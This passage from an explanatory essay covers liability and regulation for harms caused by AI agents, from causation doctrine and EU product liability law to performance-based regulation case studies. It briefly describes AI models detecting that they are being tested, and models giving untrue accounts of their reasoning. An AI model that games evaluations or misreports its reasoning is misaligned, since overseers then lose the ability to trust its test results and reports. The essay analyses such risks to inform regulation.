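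Wei and Xiong point out that withdrawing an agent's access can prevent further disclosures but can't undo earlier ones. A limit on disclosures therefore has to work before the message goes out. The amount of data is also a poor measure of the harm, since leaking one administrator's password could do more damage than leaking 10,000 delivery addresses.

Operators often can't see their agents' effects in other companies' systems. Suppose the furniture shop's agent orders 200 tables and cancels them the next day for a full refund. The shop has lost nothing, so the order uses none of its irreversibility budget. But the supplier may have turned away another customer to reserve the tables. The shop could count such losses against its budget if the supplier reported them, but it has little reason to do so unless someone can trace the loss to its agent and make the shop pay.

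## Can harm be traced to an AI system, and can someone be made to pay?

By the time the furniture shop's agent cancelled its order for 200 tables, the supplier may already have turned away another customer. To be compensated for that lost sale, the supplier needs attribution, which means establishing which system, action or party caused a harm, and to what degree. It must show that it lost the sale because of the order, find out whose agent placed the order, and sue someone who can pay.

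### Would it have happened anyway?

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The shop's order meets this test if the other customer would otherwise have bought the tables. The size of the loss is the counterfactual harm, which is the difference between how someone fares and how they would have fared without the act. If the other customer would have paid $60,000 and the supplier later sells the tables for $50,000, the counterfactual harm is $10,000.

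*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is a 2026 statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, on how English law treats accidental harm from AI. It concludes that the but-for test can in principle apply to AI, and that proving the cause of a loss is no harder with AI than in other difficult cases. The statement isn't binding, but Mills & Reeve expects it to influence judges (*FutureProof*, 2026).

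The but-for test breaks down when two causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, describe the statement's example of two waste plants, one staffed by people and the other using an AI system. Both negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution past a threshold. Whether the test works depends on the amounts. Suppose the fish die if the river receives more than 10 tonnes. If each plant discharges 6 tonnes, the test identifies both as causes, because the fish would have survived either discharge alone. If each discharges 11 tonnes, the test identifies neither, because the fish would have died even without that plant's waste.

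| Waste released | Waste if one plant had released none | Result of the but-for test |
|---|---|---|
| Two plants, 6 tonnes each | 6 tonnes, so the fish live | Both plants caused the deaths |
| Two plants, 12 tonnes each | 12 tonnes, so the fish die | Neither plant caused the deaths |
| Three plants, 6 tonnes each | 12 tonnes, so the fish die | No plant caused the deaths |

Two plants that release 6 tonnes each are both liable, but if they both double their pollution, the test clears them.

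English courts can avoid this result with the doctrine of material contribution. When several parties have each breached a duty and contributed to one harm, a victim may need to show only that a party's breach materially contributed to it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the statement's position is that nothing in principle prevents the doctrine from applying to AI. As with Meta's "material factor", nobody has fixed how large a contribution must be to count as material.

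A different problem arises when only one party caused the harm but nobody can tell which. In the Fairchild case of 2002, science could not identify which of several exposures had caused a claimant's mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. The House of Lords held that it was enough for a defendant's breach to have materially increased the risk. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that courts have not applied this approach outside personal injury. A company that lost its files because of one of three vendors' agents, and couldn't tell which, would be asking a court to extend the approach to a new kind of harm.

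### Thirty extra heart attacks

Sometimes the evidence establishes that an AI system harmed people without revealing whom it harmed. Imagine that a health service lets an AI agent decide the order in which patients get heart scans. The year before, 100 patients had heart attacks while they waited. The year after, 130 do, and nothing else has changed. The agent's share is:

(130 − 100)/130 ≈ 23%

The records may show that the agent delayed a particular patient's scan by three weeks, but not whether an earlier scan would have prevented the heart attack. On these figures alone, each patient can show only a 23% chance that the agent caused the heart attack. Civil courts generally require more than 50%, so all 130 patients would lose, and the health service would pay nothing for the 30 additional heart attacks. If 210 patients had had heart attacks, the chance would have been 52%, and all 210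 could win, including the 100 who would have had heart attacks anyway.

*Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) considers the case for this kind of threshold rule and for an alternative, proportional liability. Under the proportional rule, each of the 130 patients would recover 23% of their loss, or about $23,000 if a heart attack costs a patient $100,000. The total would be $3 million, the cost of 30 heart attacks, although no individual would get the right amount.

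The total matters most if the purpose is to influence the health service's behaviour. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, gives the example of a firm that pollutes an area where some people would have developed cancer anyway. If the firm had to pay for every case, it might stop production that was worth more to society than the harm it caused.

A regulator with a limit on heart attacks doesn't need to know which 30 patients the agent harmed, but it does need a reliable comparison. That is hard to find if every hospital adopts the same agent during a bad flu season. The 30 is also a net figure. If the agent caused 50 heart attacks and prevented 20, the total would rise by 30, but 50 patients would have a grievance.

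### Who knew, and who could have prevented it?

Several companies usually contribute to an AI system. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a developer trains the model, a deployer adapts it for a particular purpose, a user applies it, and a recipient is affected by the result.

In the surveyors' case, the developer might know that its model rarely looks for backups before it deletes files. The storage agent's vendor, the deployer here, chose to give the agent a delete command. The surveyors could have found out that the temporary folder held their timesheets. The freelance draughtsman, as the recipient, knew only that his money was late. The first three parties could have prevented the loss, but each lacked a fact that another had or could have found.

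Reed and colleagues explain why companies in the chain don't pass such facts on to each other. Companies keep weaknesses confidential or don't know about them. Some risks appear only when one company's technology is combined with another's, so testing one part alone wouldn't reveal them. Deployers are often smaller and less technically skilled than developers, yet they adapt the model to the setting where the harm occurs.

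This division matters because coherent accountability requires the responsible party to have knowledge and control at the same time, according to Fraser and Suzor (2025) in *Locating fault for AI harms*. In a negligence claim, the victim must also show that the harm was reasonably foreseeable. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects the two sides to describe the same event differently. The surveyors would say it was obvious that an agent with a delete command might destroy something valuable. The vendor would say nobody could have predicted that a timesheet program would keep its only records in a temporary folder. Abungu argues that a novel or obscure causal path shouldn't excuse a developer, which seems right when the general danger was plain.

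Fraser and Suzor also think fault is easier to find than it looks. Instead of looking for one faulty output with a technical cause, they treat a hazard as a set of conditions, including what the system can do, where people use it and how organizations run it. Fraser's *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability* applies this approach to companion chatbots that encouraged users to harm themselves. Companies had marketed some of these chatbots to people with mental illness, made them available to children and offered "cruel" or "psychopathic" personas. The danger of this combination was foreseeable, even though nobody could have predicted the exact messages.

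This approach works well against careless companies, but less well when every company took sensible precautions and the agent did something nobody had reason to expect. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* proposes basing liability on the cause of the failure, which would require developers to record where each part of their work came from.

English law may place much of the liability on companies that build specialized tools on general-purpose AI models. A&O Shearman explains that the developer of a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty of care if it should have known that radiologists would miss the tool's errors. The developer of a general-purpose model probably wouldn't owe one for an unforeseeable use, because people can use the model for almost anything. A company that builds a scan-reading tool on such a model might therefore have to compensate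 patients without being able to recover the money from the model's developer.

A simpler rule makes one party pay the victim in full and lets it recover a share from the others. English hospitals owe patients a duty that they can't pass on to a contractor. If a fault in a supplier's diagnostic tool injures a patient, the hospital may have to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution, and can then claim a contribution from the supplier. The patient doesn't have to work out which company made the mistake. Reed and colleagues also think the user of an AI system should remain primarily responsible, but they want regulation to recognize how far each of the other companies contributed to the risk, knew about it and could have prevented it.

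### Forty funds and one bank

Companies in a supply chain work on the same product, but harm can also come from unconnected companies whose agents happen to behave alike. Reed and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models and overlapping data may settle on the same strategy without any agreement between their owners.

Suppose 40 investment funds use AI agents to trade bonds, and a bank will fail if investors sell more than $300 million of its bonds in an hour. Bad news arrives, and within an hour each fund's agent sells $10 million of the bonds. The sales total $400 million, and the bank fails. If any one fund had kept its bonds, the others would still have sold $390 million, so no single fund's sales were a but-for cause of the failure. The material contribution test doesn't make the funds liable either, because it applies only to parties that breached a duty, and selling bonds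 after bad news is ordinary prudence.

If all 40 agents ran on one model, one could look for the cause in that model. The bank might have survived without it, although the funds might have used a rival model that would have done the same. The developer of the shared model could also reply that the model's advice to each fund was sensible.

Reed and colleagues argue that AI agents could herd more strongly than people, and much faster. This is a better point than their claim that people who act alike always do so intentionally, which overlooks ordinary market panics. They report that the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026. A regulator could present the same bad news to many firms' agents in a simulation and add up their sales. That would reveal the danger before a bank failed, without anyone deciding which fund was to blame.

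Even after a disaster, looking for a single cause can lead to the wrong remedy. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. Authorities responded to the broken levee with a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the harm.

### What logs and identifiers can prove

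A complete log can prove which account sent a command, when, and which permission allowed it. An agent identifier is a code attached to an agent's requests that links them to the person or company running the agent, like a car's number plate. With this identifier, the supplier could trace the cancelled order to the furniture shop even if the agent had used an unfamiliar email address.

But an identifier doesn't prove who was in control, since a thief could be using the shop's credentials. The shop's log also can't show that the supplier turned away another customer, because that happened in the supplier's business. Combining the two companies' records would show the order of events, but not whether the other customer would have completed the purchase.

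Logs also don't reliably show why an agent acted. A language model can produce a plausible account of its reasoning, but Reed and colleagues point out that the account need not be true. Experiments may work better. According to A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce suggests that experts could use simulations to compare different inputs or safeguards.

For example, an expert might run the surveyors' request 1,000 times without a backup check and 1,000 times with one. If the agent loses the timesheets in 900 runs without the check and 300 with it, the missing check accounts for about 600 of the 900 losses, or 67%. That would satisfy a court that requires more than 50%. The expert would need the same version of the model and a copy of the files from before the loss, which is a good reason to make developers and users keep both.

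Companies have a reason not to keep records. Reed and colleagues observe that a firm with little monitoring can plausibly claim ignorance, while thorough monitoring produces evidence that can be used to hold it liable. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) fears that liability will also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which would be especially harmful because society relies on developers to discover them. English courts can partly correct the incentive by drawing inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records left the facts uncertain.

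### Liability or regulation in advance?

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) sets out the standard comparison between making firms pay for harm and regulating them in advance, and identifies four considerations for choosing between them.

| Consideration | Liability works better when | Regulation works better when |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Firms understand the risk better than officials do | Officials understand it at least as well |
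| **Ability to pay** | The firm can pay for all the harm it might cause | The harm could exceed the firm's assets |
| **Chance of a lawsuit** | Victims can tell who harmed them and have reason to sue | The source is hard to trace, or each loss is small |
| **Administrative cost** | Accidents are rare, so few cases reach court | Checks cost less than the lawsuits they prevent |

For a storage agent, most of these considerations favour liability. The vendor knows its product, and a customer who loses files will usually notice and know whom to sue. Liability works much less well against AI-assisted fraud that costs each of a million victims $1,500, because few victims would find the culprit and even fewer would sue. Shavell (2008) cites estimates that running the liability system costs at least a dollar for every dollar victims receive.

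Courts could adjust for untraced harm by raising the damages. Shavell shows that if an injurer has to pay for harm *h* with probability *q*, damages of *h*/*q* restore the right incentive. Suppose victims identify the responsible agent in one case out of four, and each loses $10,000. The company should then pay $40,000 in the case that reaches court, an average of $10,000 per victim. But to estimate *q*, a court has to estimate how much harm nobody has traced.

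Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concludes that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally an advantage. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information, while liability gives firms too little reason to take care because they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. By the same reasoning, AI developers' superior knowledge favors liability, even when disasters are possible, and the two weaknesses of liability favor regulation.

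### A $50 billion harm and a $1 billion firm

In Shavell's basic model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. The probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as it spends more. If the firm must pay for the whole harm *h*, it will choose the *x* that minimizes:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

This is also the total cost to society, so the firm's interest matches the public's unless the firm can't pay. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm, and a safeguard costing $50 million a year would halve that chance.

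| Expected cost per year | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to society | $500 million | $250 million |
| Society's total, including the safeguard | $500 million | $300 million |
| Damages the firm would pay | $10 million | $5 million |
| The firm's total, including the safeguard | $10 million | $55 million |

The safeguard would save society $200 million a year but cost the firm $45 million. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calls such a safeguard cost-justified because it costs less than the expected reduction in harm. A firm that considered only legal damages would spend no more than $5 million on this one.

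Real firms also worry about their reputations and about criminal charges, and the largest AI developers are worth far more than $1 billion. But Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance. Weil argues that beyond that point, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster might be.

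### Insurance, strict liability and punitive damages

Compulsory insurance would make the firm pay for the risk before anything went wrong. If an insurer covered the full $50 billion and charged the expected loss, the premium would be $500 million without the safeguard and $250 million with it. The firm would then spend $50 million on the safeguard to save $250 million on the premium. If it couldn't afford the lower premium, it would have to make its system safer or stop. It wouldn't buy this much cover voluntarily, since nearly all of it protects other people. Weil therefore wants insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

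An insurance premium gives a firm the right incentive only if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is. When insurers can't, they usually sell partial cover, so the firm bears some of the loss and has a reason to take care. This doesn't work when the uninsured part of the loss is still more than the firm is worth. Insurers would also have to price the risk, and the experts in Murray and colleagues' study couldn't agree on the figures for an ordinary ransomware attack.

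Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm it causes, however careful it was. Weil compares advanced AI to dynamite and pet tigers, whose owners are already strictly liable under American law. Courts don't have to decide how much care was reasonable, and firms have to consider how much of a risky activity to do. Suppose an agent earns its operator $3 per task, costs $1 in precautions and still causes an average of $4 in harm. A careful operator would keep $2 per task under negligence, leaving victims to bear the $4, but would lose $2 per task under strict liability and stop.

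Ramakrishnan defends negligence because it can better account for benefits to people who never pay for them. If each of those tasks also produced $5 of benefit for the public, stopping the agent would be a mistake. Ramakrishnan would instead make negligence easier to prove. When a model does something very like a crime or an intentional wrong, or is clearly less safe than people could legitimately expect, a victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would help victims of a hack by an AI agent, because they can't know what the developer did wrong.

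Neither rule lets a court collect more than a firm has. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes collecting the shortfall earlier, through punitive damages in cases where the harm was small enough for the firm to pay for. In the example above, the firm could not pay for $49 billion of the possible harm. Suppose the firm can expect 1,000 smaller accidents of the same kind, each costing $10 million, for every disaster. A court could add $49 million to the damages for each small accident, which would give the firm a reason to fix the shared cause.

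The method depends on knowing how often small accidents precede a disaster, which nobody can measure for a disaster that has never happened. Firms could also learn to avoid the small accidents without making a disaster less likely. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an online discussion of the proposal, acknowledges this danger and proposes basing punitive damages heavily on how closely the risk of the accident is linked to the risk of disaster. A firm would then pay little extra for an accident if preventing it wouldn't make a disaster less likely. Weil also accepts that liability probably won't deter disasters that are unlikely to produce near misses.

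Despite these limits, Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the view that liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Ramakrishnan holds that view and sees an urgent need for government bodies or independent experts to check how developers investigate and reduce risks. On Shavell's criteria, Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger for sudden catastrophes, because a firm that expects to be bankrupt or destroyed afterward has little to fear from a lawsuit. Weil's is stronger for recurring harms, since developers can learn from each judgment.

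### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Manufacturers must pay for damage caused by a defective product even if they weren't careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale.

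The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court must presume some of these in certain circumstances:

- It presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
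- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It presumes either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely.

Suppose someone asks a new AI agent to clear a cache and the agent erases their family photographs, as Google's Antigravity erased a user's drive. The owner could argue that this was an obvious malfunction. If the court agreed, it would presume a defect, and since lost files are typical of such a defect, it would presume the causal link too. The owner wouldn't have to explain how the model works. The manufacturer could still try to rebut either presumption.

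These rules weaken the incentive to withhold logs, but not the incentive to avoid keeping logs in the first place, because a manufacturer has to disclose only evidence that it has. A claimant without logs might still benefit from the rule on excessive difficulty. Earlier court decisions also allowed some statistical evidence. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling that a pacemaker from a group with an abnormally high failure rate could count as defective without proof that it was faulty itself. Claimants might use similar reasoning against a version of an AI agent that loses files unusually often.

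The Directive also deals with much of the supply-chain problem. A company that builds a model into its product is liable for defects in the model, and the model's developer can be liable too. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it counts as a manufacturer. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them and leave them to divide the cost.

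A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. AI developers will probably rely on this defence when an agent does something unprecedented. The defence should fail if other researchers had already described the flaw, even if the developer hadn't heard of it. Member states may abolish the defence for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it.

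The Directive doesn't cover most of the losses in the surveyors' story. Only natural persons can claim compensation under it, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that isn't exclusively for professional use, and the loss of data that isn't for professional use. The surveying company is not a natural person, and its timesheets are professional data. The draughtsman is a natural person, but late payment isn't on that list.

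The European Commission's proposed 2022 AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including some that product liability doesn't cover. The EU has since dropped it, as Mishcon de Reya notes. Mozilla (2025) still argues for a similar system in which companies along the AI supply chain share responsibility for their faults, and victims get a lighter burden of proof and better access to evidence. English law is narrower than the EU's new Product Liability Directive, since its strict product liability probably doesn't cover software supplied on its own, though the Law Commission plans to review this. For now, a European or British company that loses its records to an AI agent must rely mainly on its contract with the vendor or prove that someone was at fault.

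## What happened when regulators set results instead of methods?

A liability claim reaches court only after someone has suffered a loss. A regulator can instead require a result in advance and leave the method to the firm. Nearly 4,000 years ago, the Code of Hammurabi required builders to make the walls of a house solid, without specifying how. Modern governments have set results for diesel engines, houses and aircraft, and some now set them for companies that use AI.

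### The case for setting results

*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) summarizes a Harvard workshop of researchers and officials from a dozen American agencies. The main argument for performance-based regulation is that each firm can look for the cheapest way to achieve the result, and can switch when someone invents a better one. A rule that names a technology goes out of date as technology improves. Setting a result also forces regulators to discuss what they want to achieve, whereas regulators who just require a particular valve may never ask how many explosions it prevents.

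Regulators can define the required result loosely or exactly. A loose rule might require a railway to control the plants beside its track so that they don't become a fire hazard or block the view, while an exact rule might require it to keep them at least three feet from the track. The loose rule covers a tall tree that stands 20 feet from the track and hides a signal, but the railway and the inspector may disagree about whether the tree violates it. The exact rule is easy to enforce but allows the tree.

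Coglianese (2017) warns in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that rules that set results can work poorly when nobody can adequately define, measure or monitor performance. The regulator must also be able to trace a bad result to a firm and act before the damage becomes too great.

A sensor in a factory chimney can measure pollution continuously, but no sensor can measure the likelihood of a rare catastrophe, so firms have to estimate it with models. One workshop participant feared that this would lead to "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms sincerely interpret their models in their own favour. For severe risks, regulators may do better to prescribe a design known to work well, but this is less useful for advanced AI because nobody has such a design.

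Coglianese and colleagues searched for systematic studies comparing performance standards with other kinds of rules and found none. Individual cases can therefore show how performance standards succeed or fail, but not how often they do so.

### Engines that passed the test

American rules limit how much pollution a diesel engine may emit and let the manufacturer decide how to comply. In the 1990s, heavy truck engines had to pass a laboratory test. According to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, the test covered more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. The engines passed, but after some time on the road their computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to improve responsiveness, which increased emissions.

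Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that these trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides. By one estimate, this was like adding 65 million cars a year to American roads, and it may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued in 1998, and the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, the agency's largest settlement at the time.

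Volkswagen later used the same trick for nearly seven years. Its cars met the limit in the laboratory but emitted more than 40 times as much on the road. The scandal led to a $14.7 billion judgment and the chief executive's resignation.

Volkswagen's pollution was measurable all along, and researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the company's cheating by testing cars on ordinary roads. Regulators had made the mistake of relying on a laboratory test that the cars' software could detect. Tests of AI models have the same weakness when a model can detect that it is being tested. The equivalent of a road test would be to inspect a random sample of an AI agent's real work without warning the company responsible for it.

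A firm can also meet a standard honestly and create a new danger. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* gives the example of American rules that required medicine containers to be hard for children to open. Adults struggled with them too, so some left the containers open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Early air bags passed a crash test that used dummies the size of an average man, but they put children and smaller adults at additional risk.

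A limit on lost files could have a similar effect. The storage agent's vendor could meet it by secretly keeping a copy of everything the agent deleted, including medical records that a clinic had a duty to destroy. Fewer customers would lose files, but one break-in at the vendor could expose all the copies.

### Rot inside the walls

New Zealand's Building Act 1991 replaced detailed construction standards with a code that set out what a building must achieve. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that builders could use new materials and designs if tests, expert advice or comparisons with approved documents showed they would meet the code. The Act also allowed private certifiers to compete with local councils for inspection work.

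From the mid-1990s, Mediterranean-style houses became popular in New Zealand. They had no eaves, and often no gap behind the cladding to let water drain. Many had untreated timber frames. Heavy rain in New Zealand often comes with strong wind, which drove water through cracks and joints, and the trapped moisture rotted the frames.

In 2009, PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes were affected by leaks. Its central forecast was 42,000 homes and NZ$11.3 billion in repair and related costs. The NZ Herald cites a 2019 book by Peter Dyer that puts the figures at at least 174,000 homes and NZ$47 billion. Both estimates work out at about NZ$270,000 per home, so they differ mainly in the number of leaky homes.

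Layton warns against treating the NZ$11.3 billion as the net cost of the reform. In 1991 prices it is only NZ$5.6 billion, and some of these houses might have leaked under the old rules too. The reform may also have made other buildings cheaper or better, and Layton thinks it conceivable that the benefits outweighed the costs. This is a fair point about the accounting, but a net benefit would not compensate the owners of the rotting houses.

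The rules failed partly because the damage was slow and hidden. An inspector could approve a new house years before anyone noticed the rot, and by then builders had repeated the design thousands of times. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* also blames weak feedback in a system that each local authority ran separately. It adds that insurance and tort law had limited ability to identify and price the main causes.

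It was also unclear who was responsible. A 2009 government review found that many designers thought the builder had to make sure the work met the code, while builders thought this was the job of the authority that approved it. By the time owners sued, many of the other parties had gone out of business or disappeared, which often left the council to pay. The government eventually offered a scheme in which it and the local council would each pay a quarter of approved repair costs. For a NZ$270,000 repair, the owner would still have to pay NZ$135,000 or recover it from someone else.

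According to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, New Zealand replaced the system in 2004 with one that was still performance-based but more conservative.

AI coding agents could cause similar delayed damage. If an agent wrote software with a security flaw that attackers discovered four years later, a regulator that counted break-ins would record none until then, even as thousands of companies installed the software. The agent's vendor might no longer exist by the time those companies sought compensation.

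### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators have had more success with a numerical limit. For an airliner, any system failure that would cause a catastrophe must be extremely improbable, which engineers interpret as about one in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from accident records. There had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them:

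(1/10,000,000) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of its parts. This is the kind of prediction that worried the Harvard workshop, but aviation has several checks on it. Engineers have long records of how parts fail. Manufacturers must get a design approved before the aircraft carries passengers. Crashes are very hard to hide, and public investigators look for their causes, so a bad prediction is likely to be discovered.

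People also agree about the goal of aviation safety. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) observes that nobody disputes that aeroplanes shouldn't fall from the sky, but people disagree about what makes an AI system fair.

Even in aviation, the numerical limit doesn't work for software, because engineers have no reliable way to calculate the probability of a programming error. Hadfield and Clark explain that manufacturers can instead follow DO-178C, a detailed industry standard for developing and testing aircraft software. The standard requires more checks for software whose failure would have worse consequences. Regulators therefore set a result for hardware but rely largely on prescribed methods for software, the part of an aircraft that most resembles an AI system.

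Predictions about people can also go wrong. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly if a new flight-control system on the 737 Max malfunctioned. In two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, the pilots didn't respond as expected, and 346 people died. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide within days of the second crash. They could act quickly because the failures were obvious and every aircraft had a known manufacturer and owner. An AI agent's failures may not be obvious, and its developer and owner may not be known.

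### From absolute duty to due diligence

Data protection law and British financial regulation already require companies that use AI to achieve certain results. Reed and colleagues explain that, in theory, the reason for a failure is irrelevant under both. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whoever decides why and how to process personal data must comply with the regulation's principles and be able to prove it. A company that lets an AI agent make those decisions has itself decided how to process the data, so it can't blame the agent.

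Regulators have applied this reasoning to AI systems. In March 2023, Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT because its answers included personal data without legal grounds. French, British, Italian and Greek regulators held Clearview AI responsible for collecting more than three billion facial images, even though its software had collected them automatically.

The clearest case is the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. It then recovered money from them in ways that caused serious long-term damage. The tax authority argued that it hadn't broken the rule against discriminatory profiling, because no human had decided to discriminate and the cause was a poorly understood AI model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because an organization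 is responsible for the decision-making systems it uses. According to Reed and colleagues, a parliamentary inquiry confirmed that approach in 2020.

The tax authority had no excuse because it had a duty to achieve a result, but that duty didn't prevent the harm. Someone had to notice the pattern across thousands of cases, and each applicant could see only their own.

Reed and colleagues argue that these apparently absolute duties are softer in practice. First, regulators publish guidance on how to comply, and their enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm that followed this guidance will only have to prevent the failure from happening again. Second, regulators mainly ask firms to set up systems for managing risk. These systems can reduce risk but never eliminate it, so regulators find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure. Reed and colleagues call the effective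 standard "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but less strict than an absolute duty.

Suppose a British bank's AI agent emails one customer's statement to a stranger. The bank had tested the agent, monitored it and followed guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. The ICO would probably tell the bank to fix the problem. If the agent did this with 5,000 customers' statements, the ICO would be more likely to fine the bank, because its policy is to use stronger powers as failures become more frequent or severe. It can use its strongest powers immediately in a serious case.

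This is a reasonable way to treat an isolated mistake, since a large fine wouldn't make a careful bank much more careful. But the regulator is now judging how well the bank managed the risk, which is close to management-based regulation. Firms also can't be sure what due diligence requires for AI agents. Reed and colleagues found in mid-2026 that the ICO's AI guidance covered only systems from before generative AI, and that none of the regulators they examined had finished guidance on autonomous AI.

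British financial regulation may soften further. The Financial Conduct Authority had suggested it was unlikely to accept an AI system's autonomy as a defence, but its 2026 Mills Review left the question to future reform of liability law.

### Regulating a Swiss army knife

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare a general-purpose AI model to a Swiss army knife, because one product can do many jobs and cause many kinds of harm. In their example, a restaurant uses a model to take orders. A regulator could test how often it gets an order wrong. If the restaurant then lets the same model answer questions about allergies, a mistake could kill someone, and the order test would not detect that risk. The model could also insult customers, which would require another test. Unless the regulator can specify every problem in advance, its standards will be incomplete. Coglianese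 and Crum also consider liability insufficient on its own, because it applies only after the harm and the cause may be hard to prove.

The argument against performance standards is convincing for developers of general-purpose models, who can't know every use, but weaker for companies that sell a finished product. Coglianese and Crum themselves accept that a performance standard could apply when someone uses a general-purpose model for one well-defined job, such as checking legal citations. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets such a standard for self-driving vehicles, which must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Reed and colleagues suggest a similar test for AI in other regulated work, with experts in the field judging whether the system did at least as well as a person.

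Regulators can set a limit on a particular harm, such as lost files, even for a general-purpose product. For everything they can't specify, Coglianese and Crum recommend management-based regulation, with emergency audits if a dangerous defect is found and a way for users to report harm.

Some evidence from other industries suggests that this works. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found toxic air pollution was lower in American states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and that foodborne illnesses fell after food safety plans became mandatory. They also suggest that an outside review might have prevented a death in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving test car hit a woman crossing a dark street. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't classify her, and the safety driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. A reviewer might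 plausibly have asked for more testing at night, though it is easier to think of the right test after an accident.

### When the paperwork is perfect

Management-based rules can fail if firms produce the documents without managing the risk. Coglianese's essay *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, warns that impact assessments and audits can become "rote paperwork exercises", even at firms that take them seriously at first. According to the essay, the evidence that management-based regulation can reduce risk is clearer than the evidence on its long-term effects.

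Reed and colleagues see this danger in the EU's AI Act. An official can check whether a company tested its system, completed the documents and reported incidents without judging whether the system is safer. Those steps improve safety only if lawmakers correctly predicted which steps would prevent harm. Most duties on a business that uses a high-risk system require it to take care, for example by assigning competent people to oversee the system, but don't guarantee that the system will cause no harm.

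Hadfield and Clark find a similar gap in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It requires a business to set its own objectives, assess the effects of its AI systems, train its staff and keep records. It doesn't specify how to measure fairness or how much risk is acceptable. Under a standard like this, the storage vendor could set itself the goal of destroying the files of no more than one customer in 100. It could document its work perfectly and pass an audit while destroying the files of 1,000 times as many customers as a limit of one in 100,000 would allow.

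The public may also find it hard to check such standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that the International Organization for Standardization had published by mid-2022, and the licence barred them from sharing the documents. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that European standards which EU law relies on must be freely available.

Outside audits help only if the auditor has the skill and authority to decide that a risk assessment is poor. Coglianese and Crum therefore want regulators with enough money, expertise and staff to keep checking. The same resources would make it easier to enforce limits on results, so a government that chooses management-based regulation still has to understand the technology.

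### Buying regulation from a private company

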